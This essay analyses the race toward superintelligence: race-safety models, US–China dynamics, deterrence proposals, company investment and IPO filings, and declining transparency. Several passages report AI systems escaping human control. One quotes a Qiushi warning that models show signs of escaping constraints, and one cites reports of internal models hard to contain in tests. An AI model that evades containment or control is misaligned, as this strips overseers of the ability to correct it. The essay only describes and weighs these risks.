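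A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time and succeeds in 90% of those cases, so its expected payoff rises to about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so they undercut each other until both reach a safety level of 0.5. Neither goes lower, because dropping to 0.4 would raise a team's chance of winning to 59.5% but reduce its expected payoff to 0.24. At 0.5, each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would be with complete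 safety, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

In general, teams without any information choose

s = µ / (e × n),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. The formula balances two effects of cutting safety by a small amount ε. The team's chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n.

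If each of n teams knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level s = x / (en − e + 1), where e is the enmity between teams. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's safety level is half its capability. The stronger of two random teams has an average capability of 2/3, so the winner's average safety is 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 2/3.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, e. With an enmity of 1, a leader at 0.7 whose rival is at 0.5 chooses a safety level of only 0.2, which leads to disaster 80% of the time. If it were any more careful, the rival could overtake it while still taking some precautions, and would prefer that to losing. The average gap between two random teams is 1/3, so the overall chance of disaster is again 2/3.

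The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. The one exception is that extra teams can make it slightly safer when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

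Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, teams that know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities are always at least as safe as teams that have some of this information. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks.

The model assumes that safety work only slows a team down. In practice, some of it also improves the product, because customers don't want an agent that deletes their files. The model also assumes that teams judge the danger accurately. A team that thought its safety level was 0.9 when it was really 0.5 would cause far more disasters than it expected.

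### When nobody can see the finish line

In the model, the race ends when one team builds the AI. Everyone knows that it has, and the outcome depends on how careful that team was. Without an agreed test for superintelligence, none of this is guaranteed.

An unclear goal might make the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues noted in 2013 that AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was, which put them close to the safest column of the table. Companies have since learned much more about their own and their rivals' progress from benchmarks and time horizons. In this model, a good public measure of superintelligence could therefore raise the risk, even though governments might need it to enforce a limit.

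But a race without a visible end may go on much longer. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in many rounds, where the fastest team collects a small benefit in each round and a far larger prize for completing the last. A team can go faster by ignoring some safety procedures. Suppose winning a round is worth 10, the final prize is worth 1,000, and the teams think there is a 1% chance that this round is the last. Being fastest is then worth 10 + 0.01 × 1,000, or 20. If the teams now believe the chance is 10%, it is worth 110, although the technology hasn't changed. A confident announcement that superintelligence is near could therefore tempt competitors to skip safety procedures, even if the announcement is wrong.

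The total risk also grows with each round. If each round carries a 2% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster reaches about 50% after 34 rounds.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race because a healthy lead would let it "cash in" part of that lead for extra safety work at the critical moment. This plan is reasonable if the government can tell how close superintelligence is and how far behind its rivals are. If it can tell neither, it may use up its lead too early or, more probably, keep waiting for a clearer sign that the moment has come.

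### The argument that China isn't racing

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one. It warns that competition could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely, and it looks for ways to describe AI development that would promote collaboration.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, has since gone further and called the US–China race largely a fiction. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he writes in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), and he thinks only one side is trying to win. In The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argue that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that China's leaders have not made AGI a national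 target. They conclude that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

China's plans mostly support this. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, finds no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, China's main AI plan. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose" AI, which suggests a widely useful technology more than one that rivals the human mind.

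Some of the American evidence for a race came from people who stood to gain from it. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Such claims may still be true, but the motive to exaggerate is a good reason to want evidence from someone else.

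Ó hÉigeartaigh worries most that belief in the story could make it true. If Chinese leaders come to believe that the United States is racing for permanent dominance, they may decide they have to race too.

### The argument that the race is real

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Hardly anybody disputes the first. The argument for the second is stronger than Ó hÉigeartaigh's phrase "dangerous fiction" suggests.

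Official plans are weak evidence of what a government will do with a technology of military importance. The United States didn't announce the original Manhattan Project, and a country that is behind has good reasons to play down its ambitions. Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, agree that China is ahead in spreading AI through society but say it has "by no means de-emphasized" AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's Eddie Wu treats superintelligence as the final stage of AI development.

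A country also doesn't have to aim for superintelligence to reach it. Suppose Chinese companies want only better factory software and coding assistants, but the models that run them keep improving. If American companies stopped for two years, the Chinese models might overtake theirs anyway. How much of a lead is lost by slowing down depends on how fast the follower is improving, whatever its reasons. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves credit Zhipu and DeepSeek with matching the performance of leading Western models in 2024.

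A report from the Austrian institute oiip calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the two superpowers, meaning the prize goes to whoever gets there first. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, explain how this could happen in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*. If AI can automate AI research, the first nation to have such a system could gain a growing lead in attack and defence. This is Good's argument applied to states. It works without a precise definition of superintelligence, as long as the advantage grows faster than rivals can copy it.

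These points are a serious argument that the United States could lose something by slowing down, but they are weaker evidence that the Chinese government is trying to win the same contest. China can be a dangerous competitor without being in a race to superintelligence, and a policy designed for one situation may work badly in the other.

### Whether it would make sense to race

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, grant the assumptions behind the argument for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose everything might attack before the project was finished. A system that could overpower any army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept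 control, the few people in charge would have so much power that American democracy might not survive.

Whether countries would race anyway depends on what they expect from winning. Katzke and Futerman illustrate their view with these payoffs:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

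Each side does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. With these numbers, a government should restrain itself if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, that chance would have to be more than one in two.

If racing alone were worth more than the 10 each side gets from mutual restraint, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races whatever the other does. RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) describes a study which finds that competition between the United States and China could take this form. The two views differ mainly over the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a sole winner gets 20 if all goes well and nothing if it loses control or starts a war. A side should then prefer racing alone to mutual restraint only if it puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%. People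 who consider superintelligence fairly safe will therefore see a prisoner's dilemma, while Katzke and Futerman see a trust dilemma.

Even a government that fears superintelligence might race to build it if it doesn't trust its rival. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it considers those outcomes equally bad, it will build. Inspections that reduced the chance of China building it from 20% to 5% would reverse the decision.

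Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about such inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI. That seems doubtful now that companies sell some of their most capable models to the public. Inspectors could still watch the largest data centres, but Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that inspection would become harder if better algorithms made smaller data centres sufficient.

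In January 2025 Wang told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America "must win the AI war". Two months later Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) published a more cautious proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy*. They warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. They propose that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close to superintelligence, with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres.

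Deterrence of this kind needs a clear finish line more than a race does. A state that waits too long to strike can no longer stop its opponent, but striking too early means attacking a nuclear power over a system that is not close to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. The political scientist Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats.

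RAND's 2026 paper on superintelligence strategy recommends not choosing yet. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises its "Freedom of Action" strategy, under which the United States would spend money now to keep its options open. The paper describes seven possible strategies, from American dominance to developing superintelligence jointly with China, a verified global halt, and, if all else fails, protected settlements where some people could survive. The best choice depends on five unknowns:

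- how close AI is to being too dangerous to be worth its benefits
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist
- whether countries can agree to hold back
- whether one country can gain a decisive lead
- whether anyone can suppress a rival's programme.

This takes more account of uncertainty than the arguments that assume winning the race would be decisive. But the strategies interfere with one another. If the United States prepares to destroy foreign AI programmes, as one of the seven strategies requires, China has less reason to join it in a shared programme. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the United States is in practice following the paper's "acceleration" strategy, which he compares to upgrading a car's engine without fitting seatbelts.

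### What the two governments did in 2026

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's new name for AI, while the name in the Chinese text was "AI Dialogue".

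The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) reports that no written statement from the talks included this military agreement.

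These talks are only modest evidence against a race. Even fierce rivals want to avoid an accidental war, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept building missiles after they set up a hotline in 1963. A government that secretly meant to race would also promise restraint, since in Katzke and Futerman's table each country is better off if the other restrains itself, whatever its own plans. Inspections could help distinguish that government from an honest one, but neither government has announced any.

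*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (Qiushi, November 2026), an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026). The essay weakens the claim that China's establishment doesn't take superintelligence seriously. It also makes a deliberate Chinese race look less likely, since people who expect a technology to escape control have a reason not to hurry. But fear of superintelligence could lead China to race if its leaders became convinced that the Americans would build it regardless.

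China would also start well behind in computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This fourteenfold gap between two sites may not reflect the gap between the countries. If it did, and if China's effective compute grew tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate for the field, China would reach the present American level in about 14 months. That lead would be comfortable for a company selling software, but it would give a government little time to pause and make superintelligence safe.

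The shortage of chips also makes China's intentions harder to read. A government without enough chips for a huge project would sensibly promote cheap, useful AI even if it wanted superintelligence. China's choices will be better evidence of its aims if Huawei can make many more chips. A serious state project would probably have to gather computing power from many companies in one place, and Transformer reported in 2026 that the Chinese government had made no concerted move to do so.

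## Effects on investment

Companies that want to build superintelligence have to persuade somebody to pay for chips, data centres and researchers. Using the word may help them raise money by suggesting larger returns. But investors might have put the same money into AI anyway, because sales are growing fast.

### Meta and the start-ups

Meta adopted the word "superintelligence" while it was spending heavily to catch up with its rivals. In June 2025 it paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg then tried to recruit researchers from other companies. Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that only a few senior people had been offered that much, and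 that the money wasn't all a signing bonus. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted an offer of about $250 million over four years.

These sums don't show that the word "superintelligence" caused the spending. Meta's Llama 4 models had disappointed developers in April 2025, which was reason enough to hire better researchers, whatever Meta called their laboratory. Meta's forecast of its 2025 capital spending (money for long-lived assets such as buildings and servers) also hardly changed that summer. It was $64–72 billion in April and $66–72 billion in July, a month after Meta announced the new laboratory. The big increase came in its forecast for 2026.

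Safe Superintelligence Inc. is a clearer case because it has no sales to explain its funding. According to *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 智东西, the company raised $1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion in September 2024, three months after its founding. Investors valued it at about $30 billion the next year, and by July 2026 it had raised $7 billion in total. Nvidia then made what the company called a "substantial" investment, which several newspapers put at $5 billion. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, gives the valuation as $32 billion. LinkedIn listed 33 employees, which puts the valuation at nearly $1 billion per employee.

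But investors were also paying for Ilya Sutskever, who helped to invent much of modern AI. In July 2025 Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for her start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, at a valuation of $12 billion. It had no product either, and it hadn't made superintelligence its goal. A famous founder can evidently raise billions without using the word, though the word may have contributed to Sutskever's higher valuation. Nvidia also had other reasons to invest in Sutskever's company. It had examined the company's confidential research, and it makes the chips that the company will use.

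Other start-ups have raised money to build superintelligence. Reflection AI launched in March 2025 with $130 million and a plan to build "superintelligent autonomous systems". It raised $2 billion that October, but by then it was presenting itself mainly as an open American alternative to the Chinese company DeepSeek, so the race with China may have attracted investors more than superintelligence did. Harmonic, which raised $120 million in November 2025, wants to build "mathematical superintelligence", a narrower goal in a field where computers can check the answers. In early 2026 the Financial Times reported that David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, was seeking about $1 billion for a superintelligence start-up called Ineffable Intelligence. Silver, like Sutskever, had a record that might have attracted investors whatever he called his goal.

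### The largest companies' spending

Start-ups account for little of the investment. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital investments in 2026 (EconoTimes, *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending*, 2026; Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). If Nvidia's stake in Safe Superintelligence really was $5 billion, everything the start-up has raised since 2024 comes to less than 2% of that amount.

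Fitzgerald also counts how often each company mentions superintelligence in its quarterly results. Amazon and Google scored zero in October, although they account for about 57% of the planned spending. Meta and Microsoft both have superintelligence teams, but they increased their spending by less:

| Company | Capital spending, July to September 2026 | Increase on a year earlier | Has a team named after superintelligence? |
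|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | 118% | No |
| Google | $51.4 billion | 114% | No |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | 80% | Yes |
| Microsoft | About $45 billion | About 30% | Yes |

The Microsoft figures are approximate because they come from subtracting the other three companies' figures from Fitzgerald's totals. Data from four companies in one quarter can't settle whether the word "superintelligence" drives spending, but the table is hard to reconcile with a simple claim that it does. Microsoft lowered its forecast for the year by $5 billion because suppliers delivered computing capacity late.

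Amazon and Google depend on customers who are pursuing superintelligence or something close to it. *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), an analysis of Anthropic's share prospectus by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that Anthropic has agreed to buy about $114.5 billion of computing from Google, $110 billion from Amazon and $44.9 billion from Microsoft over the coming years. Amazon can therefore build data centres for an ordinary reason, to fulfil a signed contract, while Anthropic makes the much more unusual bet of pursuing superintelligence.

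### What companies tell investors

American companies must file a document called an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission before they first sell shares to the public. Investors can sue over misleading statements in it, so companies tend to write it more carefully than they write blog posts.

SpaceX acquired Musk's xAI in February 2026. When it filed to sell shares, it estimated its potential AI market at $26.5 trillion, nearly as much as the American economy produces in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). Most of that figure came from AI applications for businesses, so the estimate didn't depend on superintelligence. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX cautioned investors "not to place undue reliance" on its estimates of future markets. The share sale raised $75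 billion in June.

According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026), a shareholder group complained to regulators that the filing did not mention how many of xAI's co-founders had left after the acquisition. Investors can check these departures, unlike the size of a market that doesn't exist yet.

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. 虎嗅网 finds that Anthropic also describes recursive self-improvement as a risk, so the company is asking investors to fund a process it warns them about.

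Anthropic promises specific but uncertain benefits. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's hope that AI might cure cancer, Alzheimer's disease and the major infectious diseases. None of the quoted passages uses "AGI" or "superintelligence", and the promise of a cure doesn't depend on either word. Meta did define superintelligence for its investors in 2025, but without a test or a deadline.

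The list of risks in Anthropic's IPO filing is unusually long. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public. The risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and a warning that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a disaster.

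The length is only weak evidence of how worried Anthropic is, since lawyers have good reason to list anything that could go wrong. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down the danger, mentioning human extinction only briefly so that it sounds like a normal business.

### The argument that the prize drives the spending

In *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (2026), the blogger John Gruber argues that Anthropic's share sale makes sense only if the company is about to win a race to a "godlike super intelligence" that will take over the world.

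A little arithmetic shows how such a prize could justify spending that ordinary sales would not. Suppose a company wants to spend C on data centres and expects them to bring in R from ordinary customers. It also sees a probability p that they will help it reach superintelligence first, which would be worth V. Its expected profit is

R + p × V − C.

If a company's data centres cost $100 billion and ordinary customers will pay only $80 billion, the company expects to lose $20 billion. A 1% chance of winning $10 trillion from superintelligence adds $100 billion, so the company expects to gain $80 billion. If the prize is worth only $1 trillion, the same chance adds $10 billion and the company still expects to lose $10 billion. The decision depends on the size of the prize and the chance of winning it, and nobody can measure either. Someone who believes that the prize has no upper limit can justify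 any budget, however small the chance of winning.

An undefined goal also makes it harder for investors to tell when a company has failed. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October that the company's cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, a forecast that anyone will be able to check. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) announced in July that its research was now "worth scaling", but outsiders can't verify this because the research is confidential. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested in August that a product might be close. A product would give investors something to judge, but even a bad one wouldn't prove that the company had failed to make progress towards superintelligence.

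A company with an undefined goal can still run out of money, and its investors can refuse to provide more. Investors may also insist on a more definite condition when their own payments are at stake. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, replaced AGI with a date in their contract.

### The argument that sales explain it

Anthropic's sales have grown fast enough to justify heavy spending even without superintelligence. 虎嗅网 reports revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Customers who had been with Anthropic for a year were spending about nine times as much as before. Computing and infrastructure cost the company 160% of its revenue in 2025 but 48% in the first half of 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also notes that revenue has overtaken computing costs.

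Gruber wrote in September that Anthropic would never claim in writing to be profitable. A month later, Anthropic reported an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter. Its net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, but about $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash loss from revaluing financial instruments such as convertible notes, whose value rises with the company's own.

Anthropic has committed to spend more than $530 billion on computing and leases over eight to ten years, or $53–66 billion a year on average. To pay for this while keeping computing at 48% of revenue, it would need sales of $110–138 billion a year. Its sales in the third quarter were $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $67 billion a year, so they would have to roughly double. Sales grew by 45% that quarter, and two more quarters of such growth would be enough. Mowshowitz and Parekh put the total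 commitments nearer $800 billion, which would take about three such quarters if the payments were spread over the same period.

Growth like that may not continue, and 45% was already a sharp slowdown from the previous quarter. But it is normal for investors in a young company to bet that sales will double or triple. Gruber's argument is therefore too strong as an explanation of the spending, although investors who pay a very high price for the shares may well be hoping for more than that.

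The large companies' October results also show strong demand, according to *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Even Meta defended its spending in terms of ordinary profit, telling investors that its AI system Muse was expensive to run but that it expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

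Sales don't fully explain the investment, though, because the large companies are spending well ahead of them. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for investments, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Jassy said spreading the investment over 25 years might be more convenient, but "that's not the world that we live in". He was worried about losing a "once in a lifetime opportunity" to rivals, a reason to hurry that doesn't depend on superintelligence.

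### How to tell the explanations apart

A fall in demand would help show why AI companies are investing. If customers stopped buying more AI but the companies kept building at the same speed, the hope of a larger prize would be the more likely reason. If the companies cut their budgets, sales probably mattered more. The slowdown in Anthropic's third quarter was too mild to show much. Mowshowitz estimates from prediction markets that it lowered the company's value by only about 4%, partly because investors already knew that the quarter had gone badly.

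Researchers could also look at how a company's share price changes when it starts using the word "superintelligence". *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), by the finance scholars Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau, took this approach with companies that added ".com" to their names during the internet boom. It found that their shares gained about 74% more than expected over the ten days around the announcement. The gain was similar whether or not the company did much business on the internet. A word alone can apparently raise share prices, at least for small companies in a bubble.

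The same method would be difficult to use on Meta. Its shares rose by about 11% the day after Zuckerberg published his letter on personal superintelligence, but Meta had published excellent results on the same day as the letter, and nobody can say how much each contributed to the rise. Researchers could avoid this problem with an experiment in which professional investors read descriptions of a start-up that differed only in whether it aimed to build "superintelligence" or "advanced AI software". This would measure how the word affects what investors say they would pay, though perhaps not how it affects what they do with real money.

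Current evidence suggests that the largest companies spend mainly because of sales, and that fear of falling behind makes them spend sooner. The word "superintelligence" probably matters more for investment in start-ups that have nothing to sell, but even there its effect is hard to separate from that of the founders' reputations.

OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion in new funding at a $1.25 trillion valuation (Deutscher, 2026). It has an enormous business and also calls itself a superintelligence research company, so the valuation alone doesn't show which of these its investors are paying for.

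### Whether the spending does some good

Investors can waste money on a vague goal and still leave the public better off. Telecoms companies laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the 1990s, and many went bankrupt, but internet companies later used the cable cheaply. Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber argue in *Boom* (2024) that bubbles can be useful because they get many people to invest in the same uncertain technology at once. In October 2025, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the AI boom an "industrial bubble" and predicted that society would keep the inventions even if investors lost money.

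A vague goal also has an advantage over a precise one, because a company aiming for superintelligence can try methods that might take years to produce anything. If investors paid companies for their scores on ARC-AGI-3, companies would put their best researchers to work on small puzzle games. Anthropic reports in its S-1 that Claude has already helped it discover a molecular machine that might be useful for editing genes, a result that no benchmark required.

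The hardware compares less favourably with fibre. Google told investors that about 65% of its recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the other 35% on data centres, which can last up to 40. If the boom ended, much of what the companies had bought would be obsolete before anyone found a cheap use for it, although the buildings and their power connections would remain. The research could last much longer, but only if other people can learn from it, and Safe Superintelligence has kept its work confidential.

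## Effects on secrecy

Safe Superintelligence is secretive, and larger AI companies have also become more guarded about some things since 2023. An AI company can withhold its methods, the weights of its models (the numbers that training adjusts, which let anyone with a copy and enough hardware run the model), the existence and abilities of unreleased models, and safety incidents involving its systems. Companies give different reasons for withholding each of these, and they cite a race less often than one might expect.

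### Methods

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, data, hardware and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason for the time being. He was referring to ordinary commercial rivalry with other companies that wanted to build the same thing.

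In 2017, Google researchers published the design of the transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months to protect its position. One researcher told the newspaper that the company would not publish the transformer now.

Safe Superintelligence goes further and keeps all its research confidential. Its founders said that having a single product would protect them from short-term commercial pressure, which explains why the company sells nothing but doesn't explain the secrecy. Sutskever came closer to explaining it in his interview with Patel, when he declined to describe an idea because researchers no longer discuss all such ideas freely.

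The best measure of this kind of secrecy is an annual index from Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclose 100 items, including where they got their training data, how much computing power they used, and how people use the finished model. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled the other six from public information. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% the year before.

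The average transparency score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google six and Anthropic five.

The drop in the average exaggerates the change in openness. Four companies new to the index averaged 21.5, and without them the 2025 average would have been about 49. The researchers had also made several items harder to satisfy. The change in ranking is more informative. Of the six companies scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI were the most open in 2023 and the least open in 2025.

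The three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) sell mainly to businesses and aren't prominent in the race to superintelligence. This fits the theory that racing makes companies secretive, but business customers may also ask more questions about what they buy. Stanford HAI thinks the scores mostly depend on how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, not on industry-wide incentives.

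### Model weights

In July 2024 Zuckerberg argued for publishing the weights of Meta's Llama models. He thought that withholding them would not stop China from getting them, because spies could easily steal a model that fits on a thumb drive. A year later, in his letter on personal superintelligence, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He told investors the same day that the newest models were too big for most outsiders to use, and that sharing them might mainly help competitors. He did not mention a national race as a reason for retreating from openness.

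BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that when Meta started publishing weights again in August, Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models so that they could compete better with Chinese ones. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that the company would not say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, one of its stronger systems.

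In October, Meta released a model with 816 billion parameters (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 gigabytes and would fit on a large thumb drive. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimates that without this model and one from Reflection AI, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Meta published its model because of the rivalry with China, which people also cite as a reason to keep American models secret.

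Publishing weights doesn't reveal how a company made them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. Outsiders can run and test such a model, but they can't repeat the training.

### Unreleased models

Companies have long had models that the public hadn't seen. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. Companies now announce some models but restrict who may use them because of the models' capabilities.

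In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. Those organisations were to use it in a programme called Project Glasswing to find and repair flaws in their own software. They included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic, so keeping the model from rivals can't have been the main purpose of the restriction.

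Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) partly supports the stated reason. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The general public waited about two months for a model of the same class, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. In November, OpenAI also limited its cybersecurity model to vetted users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026).

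Much less is known about models the companies haven't announced. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, reported that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Some staff want to reserve future models for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI's said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

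The sources are anonymous, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's hundreds of mathematical manuscripts are public evidence of a gap between internal and public models, since both came from unreleased models. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a company that holds a model back for six months should have an internal horizon about three times as long as the public one, even without an extraordinary advance. "Far more powerful" could mean a gap of that size or a much larger one. Mills also reports that the internal models did not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field, so by most definitions they were not superintelligent.

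### Safety incidents

Companies have become more open about accidents. Early in 2023, a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of discussions about its technology. The company told its staff that April but did not tell the public. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024. Executives had decided not to disclose it because they believed the hacker took no customer data and was probably a private individual, which are reasons unrelated to a race.

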